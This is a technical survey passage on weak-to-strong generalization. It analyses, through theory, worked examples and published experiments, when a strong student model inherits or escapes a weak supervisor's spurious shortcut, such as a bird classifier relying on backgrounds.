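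The search also found no comparison of models trained on disjoint corpora, which have no documents or images in common. Such a comparison would show whether overlapping data causes the shared mistakes. If the models still made them, the cause might be something common to all large corpora. Spiro found a hint of this in forecasting. On questions from before the release of ChatGPT, people's errors and models' errors had a correlation of 0.87 across five subject areas, which he takes as a sign that the models learned human biases from their training text. But five points are very few, both sets of errors are again calculated from the same outcomes, and the resemblance disappeared for later questions.

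A student could share its supervisor's reliance on backgrounds even if the two had no training images in common. If people mostly photograph gulls by the sea, for example, two separate sets of photos could both contain that correlation.

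## When theory predicts that a student escapes or inherits a shortcut

Suppose a supervisor labels each of the 56 Waterbirds images of a waterbird on land correctly with probability 0.6, independently of the others. A student that assigns the majority label to all of them will be right about 92% of the time. With 560 such images, it would almost never be wrong. But if the probability is 0.4, more labels make the student almost certain to learn the wrong answer. Extra pseudolabels can remove the supervisor's random errors, but they reinforce its consistent ones. To escape a shortcut, the student needs something other than more labels to correct those consistent errors.

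### Noise in the labels and noise in the supervisor

A trained supervisor rarely makes independent mistakes, because it is a fixed function that gives the same image the same label every time. Some of its mistakes are still random in another sense, since the same model trained on a different sample of data would not have made them. Let $f_*(x)$ be the true answer for an image $x$, $f_T(x)$ the supervisor's answer, and $\bar f_T(x)$ the average answer of supervisors trained on different samples. The expected squared error is then

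$$\mathbb{E}\left[(f_T(x)-f_*(x))^2\right] = \left(\bar f_T(x)-f_*(x)\right)^2 + \mathbb{E}\left[(f_T(x)-\bar f_T(x))^2\right]$$

The first term is the squared bias, which all the supervisors share, and the second is the variance, which depends on the sample. For example, suppose three supervisors assign probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 to the correct label for a waterbird on land. Their mean squared error is 0.497. A student that learned their average, 0.3, would remove all of the variance, but its squared error would still be 0.49.

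Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, studied when a student comes close to such an average. Their average covers only the supervisors that could have produced this particular student. If the student's answers $f_S$ match it, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(f_S-f_*)^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[(f_T-f_*)^2\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[(f_S-f_T)^2\right]$$

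The student's gain equals its average squared disagreement with its supervisor. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly gains nothing, because only one supervisor could have produced that student, so there are no others to average over.

They prove that a very large student reaches this average in one setting, where the supervisor is a linear model with $d_w$ randomly varying weights and the student trains on $n$ pseudolabels, with $n$ smaller than $d_w$. If $B$ is the variance of each weight, the gain approaches

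$$B\left(1-\frac{n}{d_w}\right)$$

With half as many pseudolabels as weights, the student removes half of the supervisor's variance. As $n$ approaches $d_w$, it removes almost none, because it has enough labels to recover the supervisor's weights. If the labelling mistakes were independent, more labels would help instead. In this example a larger student also disagrees less with its supervisor, so size makes the average easier to reach but does not maximize the gain.

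A more direct way to reduce the variance is to use several supervisors. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned copies of one small language model on separate parts of the data, then trained larger models on the copies' combined predictions. On Amazon product reviews, this gave a lower test loss than using a single supervisor, mainly by reducing variance. Using several supervisors would do little about a shortcut they had all learned, such as a background cue present in every part of the training data.

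In the same experiment, bias made up much more of the loss than variance, and bias fell as the student grew. Larger students may have used what they learned in pretraining to correct some of their supervisors' consistent mistakes. But smaller students may have been worse at learning the task from the labels, and the reported losses do not distinguish between these explanations. The experiment also did not involve a known shortcut.

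### Features that the supervisor lacks

In *What Makes a Strong Model?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed a linear student trained by stochastic gradient descent, the method behind most neural network training. They divide the student's error into three parts: a mismatch between the student's and supervisor's features, noise passed on from the supervisor, and error from the student's own training. A strong student can filter out much of the supervisor's noise and approach what the supervisor would have learned from unlimited data. But if the supervisor lacks a feature it needs, it would not learn the right answer even from unlimited data, which limits what the student can learn from its labels.

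A student can inherit a shortcut from its supervisor even if it can detect the feature that the supervisor misses. Suppose the bird $y$ and the background $c$ are each $+1$ for water and $-1$ for land, equally often, and agree in 95% of images. A supervisor that can detect only the background minimises its squared error by giving each image a score of $0.9c$. With enough pseudolabels and training, a student that can detect both features matches these scores exactly by putting a weight of 0.9 on the background and none on the bird. It then misclassifies every minority image, where the bird and background disagree.

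A student that could detect only the bird would do much better. Its best fit to the same labels is $0.81y$, which has the right sign for every image. It would avoid the supervisor's mistakes because it couldn't detect the background, but a strong image model can detect both the bird and the background.

Such a student can still classify by bird if its training stops early enough. Gradient descent first learns the directions in which the features vary most, and Wu and colleagues use this to explain how students filter out noise. Because bird and background usually agree, the features vary most in a direction where both change together. They vary much less in the direction that separates bird from background, so the student learns that direction slowly.

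The table shows a linear student as it trains on the scores $0.9c$, with its weights starting at zero. In one version, the bird feature has twice the scale of the background feature in the student's representation, and in the other the scales are reversed. Each pair of numbers shows how much the bird and background features contribute to the student's score.

| Stage of training | Larger bird feature | Larger background feature |
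|---|---|---|
| Only the fast direction learned | 0.69 and 0.16 | 0.17 and 0.74 |
| Slow direction half learned | 0.35 and 0.53 | 0.09 and 0.82 |
| Both directions learned | 0 and 0.90 | 0 and 0.90 |

When the bird feature is larger, the student at first classifies every image correctly, even though its supervisor's labels depend only on the background. It switches to the background once it has learned about 37% of the slow direction. When the background feature is larger, the student follows the background from the start. Feature scale has the same kind of influence in the linear classifiers that Holstege and colleagues studied.

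The calculation gives one precise sense in which pretraining could make the bird "easier to use" than the background. It also suggests that further training on the same pseudolabels removes this protection against the shortcut. A shortcut is harder to filter out than most noise because it usually lies along a direction in which the data vary a lot.

### Correction by neighbours

Correct labels on similar images can also outweigh a wrong label. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) developed this idea in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. According to the summary of their work in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025), the student improves on its supervisor when it cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes.

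In a simplified version of the argument, the student must give the same answer to any two images it treats as similar. Suppose the supervisor mislabels $b$ images and the student copies the mistake on $u$ of them. Suppose also that these $u$ images have at least $ru$ correctly labelled neighbours. The student must then get those neighbours wrong too, so the number of pseudolabels it disagrees with is at least

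$$(b-u) + ru = b + (r-1)u$$

If $r$ is greater than 1, copying mistakes creates more disagreements than it removes, so the student fits the labels best by copying none. If $r$ is less than 1, this argument doesn't rule out copying. The full theory uses probabilities instead of counts and allows the student to be inconsistent on some neighbours.

Whether this helps on Waterbirds depends on which images the student treats as similar. Suppose the supervisor labels 53 of the 56 waterbirds on land as landbirds and gets every other training image right.

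| What makes two images similar | Images similar to a waterbird on land | Number labelled "waterbird" | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 3,554 | 3 | Landbird |
| Bird and background together | 56 | 3 | Landbird |
| Bird shape | 1,113 | 1,060 | Waterbird |

A student that groups images by background has almost no correct labels near the 53 mistakes. Grouping by bird and background together does not help either, because the supervisor mislabels nearly the whole group. But a student that groups images by shape places these birds with the 1,057 waterbirds on water, whose correct labels outnumber the mistakes by about 20 to 1.

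A less biased supervisor changes the outcome only in the middle case. If it labels 34 of the 56 images in that group correctly, correction by neighbours can raise the student's accuracy from 61% to 100%. If it labels only 22 correctly, correction lowers accuracy from 39% to zero, because most of the neighbours share the mistake.

The shape case is also likely to be more favourable than a real student's. It assumes that the student recognises a gull in both settings and must give the same answer in both. A capable model could instead learn the exception "waterbirds on land are called landbirds". The similarity between its features for the two gulls may slow the learning of that exception but does not rule it out.

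Oh and colleagues studied how this kind of correction develops during training. Their artificial images contain easy signals, hard signals or both, along with noise. The supervisor is a linear network that can learn only the easy signals, so it guesses on images with only hard ones. When an image contains both, the supervisor uses the easy signal to label it correctly, and the student can learn the hard signal from the labeled image. The student then uses the hard signal to label images on which the supervisor could only guess.

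In their simulation, the supervisor was 85.1% accurate. A student trained on 75 pseudolabels did about as well, and one trained on 2,000 did better. With 20,000, the student became almost perfect early in training, while it still disagreed with many of the wrong labels, but its test accuracy fell as it learned to fit them. Oh and colleagues suggest this happens because the correct labels have little effect on further updates once the student fits them well, so the wrong ones start to dominate.

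They found a weaker version of the same pattern with pairs of handwritten digits, some made very faint. These results are averages over five runs.

| Pseudolabels | Supervisor | Student |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.1% | 84.6% |
| 1,000 | 85.9% | 88.3% |
| 1,500 | 86.4% | 88.5% |
| 2,000 | 86.7% | 87.4% |
| 2,500 | 85.9% | 86.6% |

The student's accuracy varied by up to about 4 points between runs (one standard deviation), so the exact peak is uncertain.

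These results are encouraging for cases where the supervisor has gaps in its knowledge, but less so for shortcuts. In this model, the easy signal is always right when present. The supervisor's mistakes are random guesses on images without it, so they do not form a rule that competes with the hard signal. In Waterbirds, every image has a background, and in the minority groups it points to the wrong answer. The student can still learn about bird shape from the many waterbirds on water, but nothing in those images favours shape over background.

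### Minority shares and shared features

Liu and colleagues studied spurious correlations more directly, using a model in which the share of minority examples can differ between the supervisor's training data, the pseudolabelled data and the test data. The task is regression, so the label is a number instead of a class.

Each input has a core feature $z$ of $d_z$ independent standard normal values. The label is a fixed weighted sum of these values plus noise with variance $\sigma_y^2$. Each input also has a group feature $\xi$, which has mean zero in the majority group, mean $\mu_\xi$ in the minority group, and variance $\sigma_\xi^2$ in every direction in both.

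The group feature represents whether the background is typical for the object, not what the background is. The background corresponds to the product of the core and group features. If the core feature is $+1$ for a waterbird and $-1$ for a landbird, and the group feature is $+1$ for a typical background and $-1$ for an unusual one, their product is $+1$ for a water background and $-1$ for a land background. A model that gives weight to such products is therefore using the background.

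Both models can use the core feature. The supervisor also uses the products of the core feature with the group feature's components along $p_T-1$ directions, which are the columns of a matrix $T$. The student does the same with $p_S-1$ directions, the columns of $S$, where $p_S \le p_T$. The columns of each matrix are perpendicular unit vectors. The vectors $\mu_T = T^\top\mu_\xi$ and $\mu_S = S^\top\mu_\xi$ give the distance between the groups as the supervisor and the student, respectively, represent it.

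The similarity of the two models' group features is

$$\Xi = T^\top S$$

The sum of the squared entries of this matrix, $\|\Xi\|_F^2$, is zero if the two sets of directions are unrelated and reaches its maximum of $p_S-1$ if the supervisor's directions cover all of the student's.

The minority group makes up a share $\eta_\ell$ of the supervisor's labelled data, $\eta_u$ of the pseudolabelled data and $\eta_t$ of the test data. Setting $\eta_t$ to 0.5 tests both groups equally, and setting it to 1 tests only the minority. The supervisor fits $n$ labelled examples by least squares, and the student then fits the supervisor's outputs on $N$ new examples in the same way. Let $\gamma_z = d_z/n$ and $\nu_z = d_z/N$, so a small $\nu_z$ means there are many pseudolabels relative to $d_z$.

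Liu and colleagues derive the expected squared error of each model beyond the unavoidable label noise, for large $d_z$, $n$ and $N$. For the supervisor, it is

$$R_T = \sigma_y^2\gamma_z\left[p_T + \frac{(\eta_t-\eta_\ell)^2\,\|\mu_T\|^2}{\sigma_\xi^2}\right]$$

The first term counts the weights the supervisor has to estimate from noisy labels, which is $p_T$ for each core value. The second is an extrapolation error. The supervisor's fit is most reliable at the minority share it was trained on, just as a fitted line is most reliable near the middle of its data points.

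For the student, the error is

$$R_S = \sigma_y^2\gamma_z\left[1+\|\Xi\|_F^2 + \frac{\left\|(\eta_u-\eta_\ell)\mu_T + (\eta_t-\eta_u)\,\Xi\mu_S\right\|^2}{\sigma_\xi^2} + \nu_z L\right]$$

$$L = \left(p_T-1-\|\Xi\|_F^2\right)\left(p_S + \frac{(\eta_t-\eta_u)^2\,\|\mu_S\|^2}{\sigma_\xi^2}\right)$$

The term $1+\|\Xi\|_F^2$ measures how much of the supervisor's estimation noise the student can reproduce. The next term is the error caused by differences between the minority shares. The last term, $\nu_z L$, comes from the limited number of pseudolabels and disappears when they are plentiful.

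The gain is $R_T - R_S$. Suppose pseudolabels are plentiful and the two models use unrelated group features, so $\Xi = 0$. The student cannot represent how the supervisor's answers vary with the group feature, so it learns their average over the pseudolabelled data. This average is most accurate if the pseudolabelled data have the same minority share as the supervisor's own data.

Let $M = \|\mu_T\|^2/\sigma_\xi^2$, the squared distance between the groups relative to the variance within them. With $\eta_\ell = 0.4$, $\eta_u = 0.1$, $\eta_t = 0.5$ and $p_T = 3$, the supervisor's error is proportional to $3+0.01M$ and the student's to $1+0.09M$. The gain is therefore proportional to

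$$2-0.08M$$

It is 1.2 when $M = 10$ and $-0.4$ when $M = 30$, changing sign at $M = 25$. The student avoids two thirds of the supervisor's basic estimation noise, but the mismatch in minority shares outweighs this benefit if the groups are far enough apart.

If the two models use identical group features, then $\|\Xi\|_F^2 = p_T-1$ and $\Xi\mu_S = \mu_T$. The terms containing $\eta_u$ cancel, leaving

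$$R_S = \sigma_y^2\gamma_z\left[p_T + (\eta_t-\eta_\ell)^2M\right] = R_T$$

The gain is zero for every $\eta_u$ because the student can reproduce the supervisor's function exactly, and fitting by least squares leads it to do so. The student therefore inherits all of the supervisor's error, no matter how its images are chosen.

Partial overlap can be more misleading, because the weak-to-strong gain can be positive even when the student fully inherits the shortcut. Suppose the supervisor has two group directions, one that separates the groups and one that is only noise, and the student shares only the first. The student's error is then $2+0.01M$, for a gain of exactly 1. The student outperforms its supervisor by dropping the noise, but it keeps all of the error that comes from the difference between groups.

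| Student's group features | $M$ | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 10 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Unrelated | 30 | 3.3 | 3.7 | −0.4 |
| Share only the direction separating the groups | 30 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Identical | 30 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0 |

### How far the formulas can be trusted

The negative gain in the table is doubtful. With the same settings and $M = 30$, the formulas give a gain of 4.1 if all test examples come from the majority group and 10.1 if all come from the minority. The gain on an even mixture should be the average of these, 7.1, but the formulas give −0.4.

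The cause seems to be how the proof calculates the spread of the group feature. It treats a dataset with minority share $\eta$ as a single cloud centred on $\eta\mu_\xi$. If the data consist of two groups, as in the model's definition, the distance between them adds $\eta(1-\eta)\|\mu_T\|^2$ to the variance along the line joining them. Simulated data matched the published formulas, so Liu and colleagues presumably generated the group feature as a single cloud too.

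Including the extra variance changes the result. If the student's own group features do not differ between the groups, the gain in the case of unrelated features becomes

$$1+\frac{1+0.17M}{1+0.24M}$$

This gain falls from 2 towards about 1.7 as $M$ grows. At $M = 30$ it is 1.74, compared with 2.07 if the pseudolabelled data had the same minority share as the supervisor's data. So a mismatch still reduces the gain in this example, but it no longer makes the gain negative for any $M$. The gains of 0 with identical features and 1 with partial overlap do not change.

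A more basic limit is that both models can represent the correct rule. Each can use the core feature without any group feature attached, and Liu and colleagues prove that the supervisor would recover the correct rule from unlimited labelled data. All of the error comes from label noise in a finite sample, so both formulas are multiplied by $\sigma_y^2\gamma_z$, which is zero if the labels have no noise and approaches zero as the labelled sample grows.

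The formulas describe a supervisor that has seen too few examples to separate the bird from its usual setting. In the model, the group feature is independent of the core feature and does not help predict the label, so a supervisor with enough data would stop using it. The formulas do not cover the many supervisors that would keep a shortcut however many examples they saw. In the earlier example of blurred birds, using the background can raise average accuracy even with unlimited data.

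It is also hard to know where a real pair of models would fall between unrelated and identical features. The similarity $\Xi$ describes how alike two models' representations of the groups are, but the agreement rates researchers have measured for real models compare their answers.

### Unlabelled data without the correlation

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*. They studied a linear classifier that first learns from labelled data in which a spurious feature predicts the label, then adapts to unlabelled data in which that feature is independent of the label. Their main analysis covers entropy minimisation, which adjusts the classifier to make its predictions on the unlabelled data more confident. This method is closely related to self-training, where a model learns from its own pseudolabels.

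They prove that this process removes the classifier's reliance on the spurious feature under certain conditions. The spurious feature must follow a normal distribution in the unlabelled data. The core features must come from a mixture of log-concave distributions, which have a single peak and thin tails. The classifier must also start with reasonable accuracy on the unlabelled data, because a poor start could lead to one of the objective's bad solutions, which use only the spurious feature.

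To see why penalising low confidence can favour the core feature, suppose the core feature $x_1$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and the spurious feature $x_2$ is standard normal noise. The classifier's score is $s = ax_1+bx_2$, with $a^2+b^2=1$, and the penalty is the average of $e^{-|s|}$.

| Weight on core feature | Weight on spurious feature | Accuracy | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0.37 |
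| 0.8 | 0.6 | 91% | 0.48 |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 0.52 |

The core feature forms two separate clusters, so a boundary between them stays away from every example. The spurious feature forms one cluster centred on zero, and any boundary that depends on it passes closer to many examples. Reducing the penalty therefore moves the 91% classifier towards the core feature without using any true labels.

Self-training benefits when the unlabelled data lack the correlation, whereas in Liu and colleagues' model of weak-to-strong training, changing the minority share can reduce the gain. A self-training model changes its own predictions as it learns, so it can correct its early mistakes. A weak-to-strong student receives fixed labels, and if it fits them closely enough, it reproduces the supervisor's mistakes. A supervisor trained on few minority images is also least reliable on those images, so balancing the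 unlabelled data gives the student more of the supervisor's worst labels.

The condition on starting accuracy matters for fixed labels too, because the bird rule fits them better than the background rule only if the supervisor labels most minority images correctly. If minority images make up a share $m$ of the pseudolabelled data and the supervisor labels a share $q$ of them correctly, the bird rule's advantage in overall agreement with the pseudolabels is

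$$mq - m(1-q) = m(2q-1)$$

If $q$ is 60%, the bird rule fits the supervisor's labels better than the background rule does, by 1 percentage point when 5% of the images are minority images and by 10 points when half are. If $q$ is 40%, the background rule fits better by the same amounts. Removing the correlation from the unlabelled data therefore increases the advantage of whichever rule already fits the supervisor's labels better.

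Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds. Its accuracy on its worst group was 6.7% after one pass through the data and 60.0% at the end of training. If these figures applied to both minority groups, balanced images labelled by the finished network would steer a student towards classifying by the bird, while the same images labelled by the earlier version would steer it towards classifying by the background.

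## Experiments with supervisors that use shortcuts

Liu and colleagues tested their theory on real images, using supervisors that had learned a shortcut. Their experiments provide the most direct evidence on whether a student inherits its supervisor's shortcut. In other experiments, the supervisor's mistakes arose naturally. They provide less evidence about shortcuts but more about the effects of student size and of similarity between student and supervisor.

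### Balanced images, biased labels

The experiments used four datasets. Each has a balanced training set and a biased one, in which the spurious feature nearly always matches the label.

| Dataset | Label | Spurious feature | Minority share of the biased set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 5% |
| BFFHQ | Age of a face | Gender | 0.5% |
| BG-COCO | Cat or dog | Indoor or outdoor scene | 5% |
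| ImageNet-9 | Nine kinds of object | Background | 0% |

In the biased version of ImageNet-9, every background comes from another image of the same class, so the background always matches the class. In the balanced version, the backgrounds are random. The dataset has no clearly defined worst group, so only average accuracy is available.

The team formed ten pairs from five pretrained image networks: ResNet-18, CLIP, ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and MAE. They froze the networks and trained only a last layer. In each pair, the network that was more accurate on the dataset served as the student. "Strong" therefore means more accurate here, not larger, and two networks could swap roles from one dataset to another.

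Liu and colleagues trained a supervisor on either the biased or the balanced set, then used it to label new images. They varied the share of minority images among the new images while keeping the total fixed. The table shows how many of the ten pairs followed the main trend as that share rose.

| Dataset | Balanced supervisor: gain rose (average, worst group) | Biased supervisor: gain fell (average, worst group) |
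|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 10, 10 | 7, 8 |
| BFFHQ | 10, 9 | 8, 7 |
| BG-COCO | 9, 10 | 8, 7 |
| ImageNet-9 | 7, none | 9, none |

The mean gain was positive on all four datasets when the new images had the same small minority share as the biased supervisor's training data, and it shrank as the images became more balanced.

A smaller gain here means that the student became less accurate, because the supervisor, the test set and the number of pseudolabels all stayed the same. Balancing the groups is a standard way to reduce reliance on a shortcut when the labels are correct, but it usually lowered the student's accuracy when the labels came from a biased supervisor.

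This is probably because the supervisor mislabels more images when there are more minority images. Suppose it labels 98% of majority images and 40% of minority images correctly.

| Minority share | Correct pseudolabels | Mislabelled minority images per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95.1% | 30 |
| 50% | 69.0% | 300 |

A student might never fit 30 mistakes in a thousand, but it is much less likely to ignore 300 that all follow the background.

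Liu and colleagues provide indirect evidence for this. For two of the pairs, they plotted how confident the student was about each image after training on balanced images with a biased supervisor's labels. The images it was most confident about were almost all from the majority group, and the supervisor had labelled nearly all of them correctly. Most of the supervisor's mistakes must therefore be among the images the student was less confident about, along with most of the minority images.

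Their own explanation, from their theory, is that a mismatch between the two minority shares reduces the gain. Both explanations also fit the results for balanced supervisors, where adding minority images raised the worst-group gain in 29 of 30 comparisons. A balanced supervisor presumably labels most of these images correctly, so they give the student correctly labelled counterexamples.

The explanations predict different results when a biased supervisor still labels most minority images correctly. Adding minority images would then help the student if labelling mistakes are what matters, and hurt it if the mismatch is. The worst-group gain fell in 22 of the 30 comparisons with biased supervisors. The published tables don't list the supervisors' accuracy on each group, so we can't tell from them whether the supervisors in the other eight comparisons were more accurate on minority images.

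### Retraining on confident predictions

Liu and colleagues also propose a remedy. The student first learns from all the pseudolabels as usual. The researchers then keep only the images on which it is most confident, and train it again on the pseudolabels of those images with a loss that tolerates wrong labels. If $P$ is the probability that the student gives to the pseudolabel, this loss is

$$\ell_q = \frac{1-P^{\,q}}{q}$$

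As $q$ approaches zero, it becomes the ordinary loss, $-\log P$. Larger values limit how much a single label can cost.

| Probability given to the pseudolabel | Ordinary loss | Loss with $q = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| 1% | 4.61 | 1.37 |

Under the ordinary loss, a label to which the student assigns very low probability adds nearly seven times as much loss as one it is uncertain about. With $q = 0.7$, the ratio falls to two and a half, so training pushes the student less strongly to fit the unlikely label.

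The team tested the remedy with a biased supervisor labelling balanced images and with a balanced supervisor labelling biased images. Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 cases, and the three failures were all among the 35 cases with a biased supervisor. For the worst group, the paper's main figures are mean relative improvements of 21% on Waterbirds, 4% on BFFHQ and 8% on BG-COCO, but these combine the two situations, which differ a good deal.

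| Dataset | Biased supervisor, balanced images | Balanced supervisor, biased images |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2% | 10.1% |
| BFFHQ | 3.6% | 4.1% |
| BG-COCO | 3.7% | 11.8% |

So when the supervisor itself has the shortcut, the large benefit is on Waterbirds alone.

With a biased supervisor, the remedy helps minority groups largely by discarding minority images, because those are the ones with misleading labels. Using all the images in the second round, instead of only the confident ones, lowered worst-group accuracy by 8.6 points on Waterbirds, 3.7 on BFFHQ and 5.4 on BG-COCO. Going back to the ordinary loss lowered it by only 1.5 to 2.4 points.

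The remaining images are mostly majority images with correct labels, which fit the bird rule and the background rule equally well. Which rule the student learns then probably depends on which feature pretraining made easier to use, as it did for the DINOv2 classifiers that learned to tell cats from dogs without counterexamples. If so, the remedy removes misleading evidence but adds none for the bird rule, and it should work best for students that already tend to use the core feature.

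This doesn't explain why selecting confident images also raised worst-group accuracy by 3 to 6 points when the supervisor was balanced and the images were biased. In that case, we might expect selection to discard useful counterexamples. Liu and colleagues suggest that confident images are those in which all the relevant features are clear, so the student is less likely to rely on any one of them.

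Using the method also requires some knowledge of the supervisor. It needs no group labels for the training images, but for biased supervisors the researchers tried only three settings, keeping 20%, 40% or 60% of the images, in order to filter out minority images. Someone who didn't know that the supervisor was biased would have no particular reason to consider only those settings.

A student can outperform its supervisor, or ordinary weak-to-strong training, and still rely on the shortcut. A relative improvement of 32% could take worst-group accuracy from 40% to 53%, with nearly half the group still misclassified, or from 70% to 92%. The paper's tables report improvements but omit the student's own robustness gap and the score it would have reached with true labels. Without these figures, it is hard to tell how much the student still relies on the supervisor's shortcut, or how much of that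 reliance came from the labels rather than from the student's own features.

On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues compared their method with the earlier confidence loss from Burns and colleagues, which rewards the student during training for being confident in its own predictions, even where they contradict the labels. With biased supervisors, the new method's worst-group improvement was 32.2%, which was 3.4 percentage points larger than the confidence loss's and implies that the confidence loss achieved about 29%. Most of the benefit on Waterbirds therefore seems to come from something the two methods share, perhaps that both give more weight to the student's own predictions.

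### Do larger students copy fewer mistakes?

Burns and colleagues designed the confidence loss because they expected students to imitate their supervisors' errors. They measured success by how much of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling (the strong model trained on true labels) the student recovers:

$$\frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

Larger students recovered more of the gap on language tasks, but less of it on chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best move. When the task was to predict which of two chatbot responses people would prefer, students typically recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%.

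The team measured how much the students copied their supervisors by checking how often the two gave the same answer. A student that was always right would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right. The students often agreed noticeably more than that, so they had picked up some of their supervisors' mistakes.

But larger students agreed with the supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller ones. This surprised the researchers, because larger models have more capacity to fit wrong labels and the researchers had not stopped training early to prevent this. They suggest that the errors of smaller pretrained models may be hard for larger ones to fit, at least with limited data.

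Another possible explanation is that larger students copied fewer mistakes because they knew the tasks better, whether or not the mistakes were hard for them to represent. On a question with two possible answers, disagreeing with a wrong label is the same as being right. If better knowledge of the tasks fully explains the trend, the trend is little evidence about shortcuts that are as easy to learn as the task itself.

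In preliminary tests, Burns and colleagues compared different kinds of supervisor error and found that students outperformed their supervisors by more when the errors were harder to imitate. When the errors were easy to imitate, the confidence loss could still help. A background shortcut is easy to imitate, so the results for natural errors probably overstate how well students would do when their supervisor relies on one.

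The same worry applies to human supervisors. Burns and colleagues warn that models trained on human text may become very good at predicting what people would say, which could make human errors easier to imitate than a small model's errors were for the student models in their experiments. A strong model could then learn to answer as its supervisor would, instead of giving its own best answer. People's mistakes are also often systematic, so they resemble a shortcut more than random noise.

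Longer training made the copying worse. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. On language tasks, stopping at the peak would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, but finding the peak requires true labels, so this can't be done in practice. Stopping when the student best fitted the weak labels recovered about 10 points less than stopping at the peak. This pattern resembles that of the linear student that uses the bird at first and switches to the background later, but these experiments don't show that the mistakes followed a shortcut.

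The confidence loss had its largest effect with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, where it raised the median share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It reduced the student's agreement with the supervisor mainly on questions the supervisor had got wrong. However, it works by reinforcing the student's own predictions. If the student relies on backgrounds in the same way as its supervisor, more confidence will not help and may well entrench the shortcut.

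A student's difficulty in copying its teacher doesn't protect minority groups either. Burns and colleagues note that students also have surprising trouble fitting their teachers' predictions in ordinary distillation, where a small model learns from a larger and better one. Yet Liu and colleagues cite several studies, including Lukasik and colleagues (2021), in which distillation harmed performance on minority groups.

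### Gains from making different mistakes

If a student can correct only the mistakes it wouldn't have made itself, it should gain more from a supervisor that gets different questions wrong. Goel and colleagues tested this with four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters and three students of 7 to 9 billion. They trained each student with each supervisor on 15 of the language tasks that Burns and colleagues had used, for a total of 180 runs, all with a version of the confidence loss.

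Before training each student, they used their chance-adjusted measure of agreement to measure how similar its mistakes were to the supervisor's. Across tasks, the correlation between this similarity and the student's later gain was −0.85, so students tended to gain more where the two models had made different mistakes.

Most of that correlation may come from differences in the student's starting accuracy. "Gain" here seems to mean the student's improvement over its own starting accuracy, not over its supervisor's. An untrained student that is close to guessing on a task has a lot of room to improve, and its answers will also differ from other models'. Goel and colleagues therefore controlled for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student, which reduced the correlation to −0.35. That is still statistically significant, but it accounts for only about 12% of the remaining variation.

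They also estimated how much a student could gain at most.

| | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student after training on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Same student model trained on true labels | 86.3% |
| Questions that either the true-label model or the supervisor gets right | 89.2% |

The supervisor starts ahead because it has already learned the task from true labels. Burns and colleagues treated the score with true labels as the ceiling. Goel and colleagues argue for using the last row instead, since a supervisor may know things that its student doesn't. But 89.2% is more an upper limit than a realistic target, because to reach it the student would have to know whether it or the supervisor is right on every question where they disagree.

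On questions that the supervisor got wrong and the true-label model got right, the trained students were right 71.9% of the time. If all the tasks had two possible answers, the students repeated the supervisor's mistake on the other 28%. On questions that the supervisor got right and the true-label model got wrong, the students were right 42.2% of the time, which Goel and colleagues attribute to knowledge passed on by the supervisor.

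Some of that 42.2% may be luck. Two training runs of the same model rarely fail on exactly the same questions, so a student could get some of these right without having learned them from its supervisor. The untrained student's score on the same questions would be a useful comparison.

The students also fell back on their original tendencies more often on new questions than on those they had trained on. A student that originally preferred the core feature may therefore return to it despite the labels, but one that originally also relied on the shortcut may return to the shortcut.

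Goel and colleagues say that they have not shown that similarity causes smaller gains. Showing this would require making a student less similar to its supervisor without making it less capable, and there is no established way to do that. The tasks also differ in many ways besides similarity, such as the quality of their answer keys. The researchers did not trace any of the shared mistakes to a spurious correlation, so the mistakes may not involve shortcuts.

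### When the supervisor labels unfamiliar data

Training a supervisor on biased images and having it label balanced ones is a special case of distribution shift. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) studied broader shifts, such as training a supervisor on slides from one set of hospitals and having it label slides from another. The supervisor was AlexNet, an old and fairly weak image network, and the student was a vision transformer.

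| Images to be labelled | Supervisor | Student | Student model with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife at new camera sites | 43.8% | 46.8% | 94.8% |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 66.9% | 67.8% | 97.9% |
| Satellite images from another period | 26.2% | 25.7% | 59.7% |
| ImageNet, no shift | 54.9% | 66.8% | 74.5% |

The student recovered about 61% of the gap when there was no shift. Under a shift, it barely improved on its supervisor, and it did slightly worse on the satellite images. In another experiment, the supervisors were trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs and then labeled corrupted images. The student was less accurate than its supervisor on 11 of the 19 types of corruption.

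On the wildlife photographs, the student model reached only 46.8% with the supervisor's labels. The same model reached 94.8% with true labels, so it was capable of telling the animals apart.

On both text tasks, the larger student gained more points over its supervisor, but it recovered a larger share of the gap between the supervisor's score and its own ceiling on only one of them. On product reviews by unfamiliar reviewers, a supervisor with 0.5 billion parameters scored 66.3%. A 7-billion-parameter student reached 67.7%, recovering 30% of its gap, and a 14-billion-parameter student from the same family reached 71.0%, recovering about half. On medical questions from a different country's exams, a 70-billion-parameter student gained 1.9 points and a 7-billion-parameter student gained 0.3, but both recovered about 18% of the gap because the larger model had a much higher ceiling.

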